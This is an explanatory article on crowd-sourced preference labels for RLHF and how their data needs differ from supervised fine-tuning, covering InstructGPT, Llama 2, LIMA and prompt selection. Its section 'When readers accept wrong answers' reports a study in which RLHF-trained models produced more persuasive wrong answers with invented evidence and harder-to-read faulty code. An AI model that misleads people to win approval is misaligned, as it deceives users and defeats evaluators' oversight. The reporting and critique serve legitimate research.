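# Crowd-sourced human preference labels for RLHF, and how their data requirements differ from supervised fine-tuning

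## How a language model is trained from example answers and from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers of chat assistants usually apply it after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example answers. In their original form, both methods depend on people, who write good answers for SFT and, for RLHF, read two or more existing answers and decide which is better. OpenAI presented RLHF as crucial to the first ChatGPT, as Lambert recounts in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; current version November 2026). Other companies soon adopted the combination of SFT and RLHF.

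### What pretraining leaves undone

Both methods start from a pretrained model, or base model. Developers make one by training a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, much of it from the web. *Lecture 1* of the course that accompanies Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, describes a base model as "a glorified autocomplete" and puts the usual amount of training text at 5 trillion to more than 50 trillion tokens.

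A model that only continues text can contain a lot of knowledge and still be hard to talk to. Lambert gives the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta. The output correctly begins with George W. Bush, but continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model that the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

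Sometimes a base model gives no answer at all. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments and no story, a reasonable guess at how a web page of writing exercises might continue. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, gave a similar example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). He said that GPT-3, when asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might bring in gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage."

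Users could get better behaviour from GPT-3, for instance by putting a few worked examples before their question. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) therefore described the further training as a way to unlock abilities that the model already had. OpenAI's argument was that this training used less than 2% of the compute and data used for pretraining. Lambert finds this view plausible for light fine-tuning but doubts that it fits the newest models, in which reinforcement learning uses a growing share of the compute.

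### InstructGPT's three steps

InstructGPT is the fine-tuned version of GPT-3 that OpenAI described in January 2022. Its training method is now out of date, but the method's three steps are still the standard way to explain RLHF, and OpenAI published unusually full details of who supplied the data.

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Applicants took a screening test, partly to see how well they recognised harmful answers. Those who passed worked from detailed written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, which was easier to run with a small team. The contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and over 96% of the data was in English.

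The project first needed prompts, the texts to which the model must respond. People using GPT-3 seldom typed plain instructions, so the contractors wrote the first batch themselves. OpenAI trained an early version of InstructGPT on the answers to some of these and put it on the Playground, a web page where customers could try out models. Customers then typed plain instructions, which became the main source of prompts. The researchers removed near-duplicates, took no more than 200 prompts from any one user and stripped personal details from the training set.

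SFT came first. Contractors received prompts and wrote the answers that a good assistant would give. The researchers trained GPT-3 on these demonstrations, each consisting of a prompt and its written answer. Lambert notes that this step keeps the pretraining objective, predicting the next token, and changes only the text: the model now trains only on questions with answers, and it learns to answer.

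For the second step, contractors judged answers instead of writing them. Each contractor saw a prompt with four to nine answers, most of them produced by models that had been through SFT, and ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Each pair gives one preference label, a record that a person judged one answer better than the other. Lambert's *Lecture 2* illustrates such a pair with two one-sentence explanations of why the sky is blue. The better one describes how air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and the worse one ends with "it's basically just physics". The researchers used these labels to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training adjusts the reward model to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher number than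 the other.

The third step, reinforcement learning, did not use contractors. For each prompt, the model being trained, called the policy, wrote an answer, and the reward model scored it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's answers move away from those of the SFT model. They wanted to limit over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising after people have stopped finding the answers any better.

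| Step | Training prompts | Who wrote the prompts | What contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 13,000 | contractors and customers | a written answer |
| Reward model | about 33,000 | contractors and customers | a ranking of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | about 31,000 | customers only | nothing |

The reinforcement learning dataset contains only prompts. It needs no written answers, because the policy generates its own during training, and no rankings, because the reward model scores those answers in place of the contractors. This saves human effort, since a contractor's judgement about one set of answers also influences the scores of answers that no contractor reads. Any mistakes the reward model has learned affect those scores too.

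In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of a same-sized model trained on demonstrations alone about 73% of the time. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. They also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. InstructGPT had a larger training budget than the demonstration-only model, though. It went through the same SFT, then received tens of thousands of further prompts, and its reinforcement learning used about twelve times as much compute as the SFT. So the result supports adding comparisons to demonstrations, but it doesn't show how much the model would have improved if the same money had gone to more written answers.

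The contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, and many of those who evaluated InstructGPT had also produced its training data. To check whether the model had learned only that team's preferences, the researchers also had it evaluated by a separate group of contractors who had not contributed to the training. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group. Both groups came from the same two suppliers, however, so the result is weak evidence of what people in general would prefer.

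Training recipes have since grown much larger and rely less on human writing. According to Lambert, Tülu 3, which appeared in late 2024, used roughly a million demonstrations, most of them written by other models, and roughly a million preference pairs judged by a strong model. A final stage of reinforcement learning used about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics problems. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models and then merging their skills into one model. People still supply data where models have little to copy from, and Lambert's current examples are specialist work in healthcare and law.

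Direct preference optimisation (DPO), published in 2023, is a widely used alternative that trains the policy on the preference labels themselves, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model. The shift in an answer's probability serves as its score, and training requires no new answers from the policy. Lambert recommends that most practitioners start with methods of this family, but notes that reinforcement learning seems to have a higher performance ceiling, perhaps because basic DPO learns from answers that earlier or different models wrote.

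### Who the crowd is

The "crowd" can be paid contractors, product users or volunteers, and a developer cannot ask the same things of each group.

Contractors can take on long and tedious jobs. InstructGPT's contractors wrote prompts and full answers, ranked up to nine candidate answers at a time, rated quality on a seven-point scale, and ticked boxes for faults such as invented facts or harmful advice. A developer can test contractors beforehand and correct them as they work. But as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge, the resulting preferences partly reflect the researchers' instructions and the fact that the contractors were paid. Contractors also have to guess what someone else meant by a prompt, and may guess wrong.

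Users of a product know what they meant by a prompt, but they usually contribute only the prompt itself. OpenAI repeatedly notified its Playground customers that their text might be used for training, but it did not have them rank answers for InstructGPT. Some services do ask users for judgements, such as Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where visitors compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. The weakness of data from users is that it comes from whoever happens to use the product. OpenAI's early customers came from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which skewed the group towards the employees' acquaintances.

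Volunteers take part because they care about the project or, often, the language. They can leave at any time, so organisers tend to keep the task short. Sainz, Perez and colleagues (*Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, 2025) had about 1,680 Basque speakers write their own prompts and choose between two answers. The organisers offered prizes to the most active participants, so the distinction between volunteering and paid work is not always clear.

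### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little digital text or training data, however many people speak it. Basque and Indonesian illustrate why the definition should not depend on the number of speakers.

Little Basque text is available for pretraining. Sainz and colleagues place Basque around 50th among the languages in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which many developers take their pretraining text, with about a thousandth of the presence of English. That ratio is a rough guide to the amount of text. According to the description of Common Crawl's statistics on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, the figures count web pages by their main language, so a page with one line of Basque counts the same as a page with a whole essay. Sainz and colleagues' cleaned collection of Basque text had about 3.5 billion tokens, less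 than a thousandth of the smallest pretraining budget in the RLHF Book's lecture. There was also no existing set of demonstrations in Basque.

Indonesian has over 200 million speakers, but it lacked preference data. Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) found in *IndoPref* that the existing multilingual datasets had mostly been translated from English, which often left them with unnatural wording and foreign cultural references. Their dataset has 522 prompts and 4,099 preference pairs. Native speakers prepared the prompts and judged the answers, which came from five language models. In 2022, InstructGPT's reward model was trained on rankings for about sixty times as many prompts.

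The two shortages call for different remedies. Indonesian has plenty of speakers who could rank answers, so a developer mainly needs money and organisation. Basque also needs more text for pretraining. OpenAI's idea that fine-tuning unlocks abilities a model already has can hold only if the model gained those abilities in pretraining, and a base model trained on very little Basque may be unable to produce fluent answers for people to rank. Sainz and colleagues found that models given no plain Basque text did worse, whatever other training they received. Some languages lack both text and speakers' judgements. *Relic* (2025), a study of reward models for Indian languages, treats Hindi as well supplied and Bodo as low-resource, and says that preference data in languages like Bodo is so hard to collect that training on it at scale is impractical.

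## Example answers: what supervised fine-tuning needs and how comparisons differ

InstructGPT's contractors wrote answers for SFT and ranked the model's answers for RLHF. The written answers had to meet a higher standard than the ranked ones, because SFT trains a model to reproduce its examples, including their mistakes.

### What a model learns from a written answer

During SFT, the model receives a prompt and predicts the written answer one token at a time. Training adjusts the model to give each of those tokens a higher probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, defines the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as

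$$L = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log P(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the written answer, |*y*| is the answer's length in tokens, and *y*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub> is the part of the answer before token *t*. A token given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token given 0.01 adds 4.6, so training adjusts the model most for the tokens it rated least likely. The prompt provides context but does not count towards the loss, so, as Lambert notes, the model learns to answer prompts rather than write them.

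The formula doesn't measure whether the answer is true, useful or well written. It counts every token in the dataset as correct, so the model learns the writer's facts, tone, layout and mistakes together. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of openly released models, includes one of the company's own demonstrations. The prompt asks for a poem to help someone remember the first ten elements, and the annotator's line for oxygen is "More than eight (or Oxygen) in atmospheric make". SFT makes that line more probable, just as it does the better lines around it.

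A simplified example shows how a fault carries over. Suppose contractors write 10,000 demonstrations, and 1,000 of the answers end with an invented source. Suppose also that nothing in a prompt predicts which answers have the fault. If the model adds an invented source with probability *q*, that choice contributes on average

$$-\left(0.1\ln q + 0.9\ln(1-q)\right)$$

to the loss. This comes to 0.47 when *q* is 1%, 0.33 when it is 10% and 0.44 when it is 30%. The minimum is at exactly 10%, so the fitted model invents a source in about one answer out of ten. A model that never did so would have an infinite loss, because it would be giving zero probability to something in its training data.

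Real training is more complicated. If the 1,000 faulty answers made up all the answers about law, the model would learn to invent sources for almost every legal question and hardly any others. The method of choosing tokens also matters. If the software always picks the most likely continuation, a fault found in 10% of the demonstrations would not appear in the model's answers, while a fault found in 60% would appear every time. The model also has habits from earlier training that a modest number of examples may not overwrite.

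Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on sets of 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, in which between 10% and 90% of the answers were correct. In finance, health and law, performance rose steeply between 10% and 25% correct and then levelled off, so the model's error rate did not simply match the data's. The researchers write in their abstract that 10–25% incorrect data "dramatically" harms performance, but in their results they call the effect insignificant, so their experiment doesn't establish how much harm 10% incorrect data does.

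Faults in the prompts should matter less, since the training loss doesn't include prompts. The results in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) fit this. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored between 80.0% and 81.1% on a set of school maths problems, whatever share of its training instructions the researchers had corrupted. But the model scored 79.9% without any of this training, so there was little improvement for the corruption to reduce.

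### How a preference label differs

| | Demonstration | Preference label |
|---|---|---|
| What the person must be able to do | write a good answer | recognise the better of two answers |
| Time and cost per item | drafting and checking a whole answer | reading two answers and choosing, usually quicker |
| Information per item | often hundreds of tokens, each a target for training | one choice between two answers |
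| Standard for the answer | good enough to copy | better than the other one |
| What to avoid | no bad example | a rejected answer beside the preferred one |

Developers rarely publish the cost of a single item. Meta called reinforcement learning cost- and time-effective in *Llama 2* but gave no time or price per label. Ouyang and colleagues had InstructGPT's contractors rank several answers at once because this produced comparisons faster. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives a rough idea of what careful judging costs. People had three minutes to check an answer about a long text and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. For programs, they had ten minutes and earned up to $9. Checking a single answer for correctness takes more work than saying which of two answers reads better, but even a comparison is cheap only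 if the annotator can see the difference quickly.

A demonstration contains far more information than a preference label. Answers in Meta's comparison data averaged 234 tokens. A written answer of that length gives the model 234 targets, while a plain choice between two such answers gives at most one bit. Researchers at Meta wrote that many of them had at first preferred demonstrations for this reason. The token count overstates this advantage, though, because the model could already predict many of the tokens in a typical answer. A preference label can also address the model's current behavior directly, if both answers came from that model.

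The difference between "good" and "better" is clearest in Meta's safety data. In 35% of the comparisons, both answers were unsafe. Annotators could still choose the less harmful one, and the reward model could learn from their choice. Supervised fine-tuning on either answer would have trained the model to give unsafe replies.

Demonstrations can show a model how to refuse a request, but they can't show it a bad answer marked as bad. Raising the probability of one answer lowers the total probability of all the others, but the data don't single out any of them as worse. Adding the model's own attempts as bad examples may not help. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, studied a method that treats each demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own attempt as the rejected one. They proved that a simple form of this method changes the model, on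 average, exactly as ordinary SFT does. A rejected answer adds information when a person has judged it worse.

In the example of the invented sources, annotators might see pairs in which only one answer has an invented source. RLHF can push the share of answers with this fault well below 10% if annotators notice the invented source and reject the answer, or far above 10% if they prefer the answer because a source looks authoritative.

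### How many demonstrations a model needs

Early evidence favoured small, careful datasets. For comparison with InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of FLAN and T0, two large collections built from public language tasks. Both models did slightly worse than the one trained on contractors' demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The researchers thought this was because the public collections leaned towards tasks with easily scored answers, such as classification, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming.

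Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) went much further in *LIMA*, training a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 demonstrations without RLHF. They took 750 demonstrations from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves and selected the other 50 from an existing dataset. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers were all in the style of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers compared the model with others on 300 prompts. They rated its answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than that of DaVinci003, an older OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%.

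To find out why so little data was enough, Zhou and colleagues tested smaller models and had ChatGPT grade the answers from 1 to 6. Filtering the demonstrations for quality and style raised the average grade by about half a point. Varied questions from Stack Exchange worked better than wikiHow's uniform "how to" questions, although the two sites differ in other ways. Increasing the data up to 16-fold made no clear difference. In a separate test on the large model, adding 30 example conversations to the original 1,000 demonstrations raised the share of excellent replies in chats from 45% to 76%.

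"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" concluded that a model gains almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which format to answer in. The paper calls this the superficial alignment hypothesis, which resembles OpenAI's view of fine-tuning as a way to unlock existing abilities. It also acknowledges that fine-tuning examples take a lot of mental effort to write, and that the LIMA model was less robust than commercial products.

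Style may explain part of LIMA's success. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares models trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with those trained on 1,000 examples of a single task, such as school maths. The task-specific models did much better on their task. Yet when GPT-4o judged the maths answers using LIMA's instructions for judges, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers, many of which were wrong. Although this judge was a model, LIMA's headline figures also come from asking which answer looks better.

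Meta took a middle course with Llama 2. Its researchers replaced millions of examples from outside sources with several thousand better ones and saw clear improvements. They stopped at 27,540 demonstrations, after comparing 180 human-written answers with the fine-tuned model's and finding that the model's were often just as good. They then put more of the annotators' time into comparisons and eventually collected 1,418,091, about 51 for every demonstration. The comparisons arrived in weekly batches, and annotators judged answers from recent versions of the model, because a reward model loses accuracy when the policy's answers change. The reward model was still improving with more data when Meta published the report.

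Research since 2025 supports careful selection but makes LIMA's particular 1,000 examples look less special. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi et al., 2025) trained more than 1,000 models from twelve base models and ten English datasets. On three of the base models, 20,000 examples gave no consistent advantage over 1,000. LIMA's data brought no great gain over Alpaca or UltraChat, which are larger and less carefully curated. The best predictor of improvement was low perplexity, meaning that the base model could already predict the training text well, and topic mattered less. All the models had roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

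In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), models trained on a selected 10% of a dataset beat models trained on all of it in nearly every evaluation. The benefit of removing redundant and poor examples evidently outweighed the loss of quantity. The remaining examples should still be varied. For *From Macro to Micro* (2025), researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology kept the number of demonstrations fixed, for instance at 10,000, and changed their diversity in six ways. More varied prompts helped, but varied wording in the answers was most strongly linked to performance. This seems to conflict with LIMA's uniform style, although answers can share a tone and still use a wide vocabulary.

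Despite these experiments, developers now use large SFT datasets. Lambert says that 1,000 to 10,000 good examples can be enough for a single domain, but the million or so demonstrations for Tülu 3, a general model, came to about 300 million tokens. About a year later, the data for Olmo 3, a reasoning model from the same institute, came to about 20 billion tokens, because each demonstration now contains a long chain of working. Other projects have used more than ten times that amount. A base model can learn the manner of an assistant from a few thousand answers, but learning to reason at length in many subjects takes far more text.

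### The argument that judging is easier than writing

Jan Leike told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that publishes long interviews, that "evaluation is easier than generation for a lot of tasks that we care about". Meta's researchers made a similar point in *Llama 2*: few people are accomplished artists, but most can appreciate and criticise art. The idea supports a larger claim, that comparisons can take a model beyond what its annotators could write. The argument has four premises:

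1. A model trained only on demonstrations can't become much better than its best writers.
2. The model's answers vary, and some are better than anything the annotators would have written.
3. Annotators can tell that those answers are better.
4. A reward model can learn from their choices and score new answers correctly.

If all four hold, reinforcement learning can make the better answers common, and the policy ends up above its annotators' own level.

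Meta's researchers asserted that the skill of the best annotators limits SFT, but they did not measure this limit. It is probably looser than they suggest. Different writers make different mistakes, and a model that favours the most likely continuation can avoid many of them, as in the example of the invented sources. Developers can also look for better writers, as Zhou and colleagues did when they chose highly rated answers from Stack Exchange. Still, a model has no obvious way to learn a skill from demonstrations if none of the writers had it and pretraining did not supply it.

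Meta's check of 180 answers supports the idea that models sometimes match or beat their annotators. But comparisons can only favour answers that the model produces. Sagtani and Garg (2026) ran into this limit in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*. In their pilot, 1,200 correct demonstrations raised a model's score on the hard part of a benchmark from 0.31 to 0.79. In the full study, reinforcement learning after SFT brought no detectable improvement on familiar problems and only a third of a percentage point on unfamiliar ones. The training method compares several attempts at each problem, and it probably had little to learn from because most of the remaining errors were the same in every attempt. An automatic checker scored the answers, so human misjudgement can't explain the result. Even a perfect annotator can't use comparisons to correct a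 mistake that every candidate answer contains, but a demonstration can introduce the correct answer.

In practice, training a policy through a reward model usually works better than training it directly on preference labels. This is puzzling because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the labels it learned from, and generating new answers doesn't add any. Swamy and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, the two methods lead to the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of scoring rules. The explanation for the difference that their experiments on summarising text supported most is that the rule for recognising a good answer is often simpler than the rule for producing one, so a model can learn it from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that do well by that simple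 rule.

This explains why judging may be easier for a *model* to learn, but not whether it is easier for the annotator. A reward model trained on bad judgements will learn a rule for those just as readily. Judging is sometimes the harder task. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk by Leike, gives two examples: encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is much easier than working out whether a scribble is your signature. Leike also asks whether the tasks that matter for AI are like this. The answer is different for a poem, a long proof and a medical question.

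Poems suit the argument well because someone who could not write a good poem about the elements can still read two, choose the one that scans better or is more memorable, and check that all ten elements are there. Almost everything that makes a poem good is on the page. Readers will disagree about taste, and a crowd may favour easy rhymes, but no hidden fact would show their choice to be wrong.

Long proofs are hard for annotators to compare, even though a reader can in principle check each step of a proof without being able to discover it. One false step can invalidate a forty-page proof, and an annotator who has ten minutes may simply choose the proof with the more confident explanation. Both proofs may also be invalid. If a proof is in a formal language, a program can check every step, so the developer doesn't need annotators to judge its validity.

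The most important evidence for judging a medical answer may not be in the text. A patient can say which of two answers is clearer or kinder, but usually can't tell which has the right dose or which has missed a dangerous cause of the symptoms. A doctor can judge much more, but may need to examine the patient or look up recent research. Comparing medical answers is easier than writing them only for people who already know a good deal of medicine, and a developer has to pay for their expertise for either task.

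### When readers accept wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF could make wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote computer programs. The researchers asked 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computing students to check the model's output from before and after reinforcement learning. For the stories, they used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests as a stand-in for human judgement.

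| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. After RLHF, their wrong answers about the stories came with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence, and their faulty programs were harder to read. Even before RLHF, readers misjudged about 41–43% of the answers about the stories, where random guessing would give 50%. They misjudged 58.5% of the answers from the model trained with the task-specific reward model. The readers were native English speakers and earned a bonus for being right, but they had three minutes for passages of about 5,000 tokens.

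Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raised a serious objection to the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 article on ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a machine-learning conference. They examined the code and found that, during reinforcement learning, it had cut the stories too short for the model to answer about 86–88% of the questions. The reward model didn't see the story at all. Neither model could learn much about correctness, so training mainly rewarded persuasive arguments. The code had also truncated about a third of the programming problems. Wen and colleagues told them that the missing information was part of the design, since human judges often lack the full text too, but their paper had not mentioned this.

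Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the stories with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They used a newer language model, let it reason before answering, and gave the full story to both models. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original experiment had shown no improvement. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not rerun the other two set-ups or repeat the tests with people. They accept that optimising for human approval can produce misleading models, and note that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

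The objection weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF had this effect, but readers did make mistakes, and they did grow more confident in wrong answers about the stories. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness instead of apparent correctness, and those models misled people far less often. Both sets of results suggest that comparisons improve a model's accuracy only if annotators' judgements depend on whether the answers are right. For a crowd project, that means giving annotators the source text and enough time to read it, and sending questions they can't check to someone who can.

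## Prompts: what each training stage needs from them

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on three sets of prompts, one for each step, and the prompts did a different job in each.

In SFT, each prompt comes with an answer, so the prompts determine which kinds of request have example answers for the model to learn from. If no demonstration shows how to correct a user's letter, the model has to generalise from other tasks. In reward modelling, the prompts set the range over which scores must be reliable. A reward model trained only on answers about cooking will still score an answer about tenancy law, but nothing in its training has made that score meaningful. In reinforcement learning, the prompts determine which tasks the policy is trained on. These prompts are easy to add, but the developer has to be able to trust the score of every answer the policy writes.

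### Where prompts come from

Ouyang and colleagues describe three kinds of prompts that OpenAI's contractors wrote before the company had suitable ones from customers. For plain prompts, they made up varied tasks of any kind. For few-shot prompts, they wrote an instruction with several example queries and responses. They based the third kind on uses that people had described when applying to join OpenAI's waiting list. Invented prompts like these are less likely than real requests to include pasted text, omit background or have odd purposes. Even for prompts based on stated uses, the contractors had to guess what applicants would eventually type.

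Prompts from users show what people actually ask a model to do. Among the customer prompts for InstructGPT's reward model, 45.6% asked for a piece of writing, 12.4% were open questions and 11.2% asked for ideas. Only 2.6% were questions about a supplied text. Contractors inventing tasks would be unlikely to match those proportions. But OpenAI took customer prompts only from the Playground, not from customers' finished products, so the data favoured people who were trying the model out. User prompts probably also leave out many tasks that people have learned the product can't do.

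Real prompts can be poor training material, too. In *R.I.P.*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) started with more than 250,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. About 70,000 came from a single template for writing descriptions for the image generator Midjourney. After removing these, the researchers had two models rate a sample of the rest, and both rated 22.9% as low quality. Many of the worst were fragments of stories, film scripts or code.

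Models can write any number of prompts to a specification. For *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1 70B to write 48,000 prompts, each with four to six requirements that a program could check. One is for a graduation speech with capitalised vowels, seven words in bold, exactly three exclamation marks and a sixth sentence that starts with "today". Researchers can precisely control the prompts' difficulty, but few people would ask for such a speech. Similarly, prompts translated from English leave out what speakers of the other language would have asked.

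### How OpenAI filtered InstructGPT's prompts

OpenAI's researchers treated two prompts as near-duplicates if they began with the same long stretch of text. This rule is quick to apply and works well on templates like the Midjourney one. But it misses requests that mean the same thing in different words, and it can discard a useful prompt when two people put the same long instruction before different articles. Newer projects also compare meanings. *RMGAP* (2026), a test of reward models, pooled 5,551 prompts from seven datasets and removed 1,276 that were not in English or told the model to play a character. It then removed 712 exact duplicates and 192 prompts with nearly the same meaning as others, which left 3,371.

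The limit of 200 prompts per user prevented a few heavy users from dominating the data. Without it, one company testing a tool for product descriptions could have supplied thousands of similar requests.

Ouyang and colleagues split the data into training, validation and test sets by user. One user's prompts often resemble each other, so a random split would have put similar prompts in both the training and test sets, and the model could have scored well on tasks it had practically seen before. Splitting by user meant the test measured how well the model served new users.

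The researchers removed personal information to keep the model from learning sensitive details about customers. For example, a demonstration that replies to an email can easily repeat the sender's name.

Some of the rules made the data less like real use. Contractors skipped prompts whose purpose was very unclear. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' published methods, notes that the researchers also dropped prompts of more than 1,000 tokens. Both rules made the work manageable, but real users send muddled requests and long documents. According to the survey, OpenAI gave no further details on how it selected prompts for GPT-4 and later work.

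### Qualities that can conflict

Developers generally want prompts to be diverse, realistic, clear and suitably difficult. A diverse set covers many tasks, subjects and ways of asking. Realistic prompts resemble what users will type, and clear ones let an annotator tell what a good answer would be. A prompt is suitably difficult for RLHF if the model's answers to it differ in quality.

Improving one of these qualities can damage another. Rewriting a vague request makes it easier to judge, but the model then gets less practice with vague requests. The graduation speech is difficult and perfectly clear, but less realistic as a result.

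In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied prompt quality in five open preference datasets. They had Llama 3.3 70B rate each prompt from very poor to excellent, and a separate reward model score the answers. In most of the datasets, the preferred answers to better prompts tended to score higher. But in the coding dataset, some very poor prompts had high-scoring answers because the models answering them had filled in missing details with sensible assumptions. The correlation doesn't show that clear prompts are better for training. A clear question is easier to answer well, so its answers may score highly even if a model has little to learn from them. Both sets of ratings also came from models, so the finding is weak evidence of how people would judge the prompts.

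The researchers then built their own training set from the pairs whose prompts were rated good or excellent and whose preferred answer also had the higher reward. A Llama model trained on these 170,000 pairs averaged 54.2 over 14 benchmarks, barely above the 54.0 it reached with TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets. It did worse at coding and at following precise instructions, and the researchers found that their strict filtering for clarity had removed a large share of the information-seeking and reasoning prompts. Adding 17,000 maths and coding pairs raised the average to 55.4. Adding another 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs, with prompts of only average quality, raised it to 56.0.

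### A prompt that suits demonstrations but not comparisons

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, another test of reward models, give the example prompt "Name a color of the rainbow". Suppose an annotator has to rank the four answers "Red", "Green", "Blue" and "Violet". All are correct and equally brief, so the annotator can only go by taste. The ranking produces six preference labels, none of which contains information about quality. If several annotators happen to like blue, the reward model may learn to score it higher, and reinforcement learning could then make the policy answer "Blue" nearly every time. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling*, describe a similar problem with factual questions. When the candidate answers are identical, comparing them adds nothing to training but still takes annotators'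 time.

The same prompt works well as a demonstration when paired with the answer "Green", even though "Red" would have been just as good. A base model might continue the prompt with more quiz questions, and the demonstration trains it to answer briefly and stop.

The prompt would also be useful for comparison if one candidate answer were "Brown", or three paragraphs about optics. A weak model might produce such answers and a stronger one might not, so developers need to see how the current model answers a prompt to judge its value for RLHF.

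A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO. The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all the rewards are the same, the policy learns nothing from the group. Suppose the policy answers a question correctly with probability *p* and writes eight independent answers. The chance that the group contains both right and wrong answers is

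$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

This is 99% when *p* is 0.5, 34% when it is 0.95 and 8% when it is 0.99. A question the policy almost always gets wrong is as wasteful as one it almost always gets right.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly described training recipe, found many such questions when training a model to search the web. Over eight attempts per question, the model always succeeded on 31.4% of the questions and never on 15.5%. The recipe kept only those the model had answered correctly one to three times. Together with an earlier filter, this reduced 36,614 questions to about 2,200.

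### Experiments on choosing prompts

A larger set of prompts doesn't necessarily improve RLHF. Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance added 5 million prompts to an existing 1 million and saw no gain (*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). On about 90% of the new prompts, their reward model rated the model's answer above a reference answer. The researchers read the answers and found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the reference.

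They then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, reasoning that these were harder and less open to over-optimisation. Keeping 20% or 50% gave worse results. With the selected prompts, a model of about 150 billion parameters had an average test score of 35.1, compared with 34.0 when trained on the original million. When the researchers also concentrated on maths and coding early in training, the overall score from human evaluators rose from 64.4 to 67.6.

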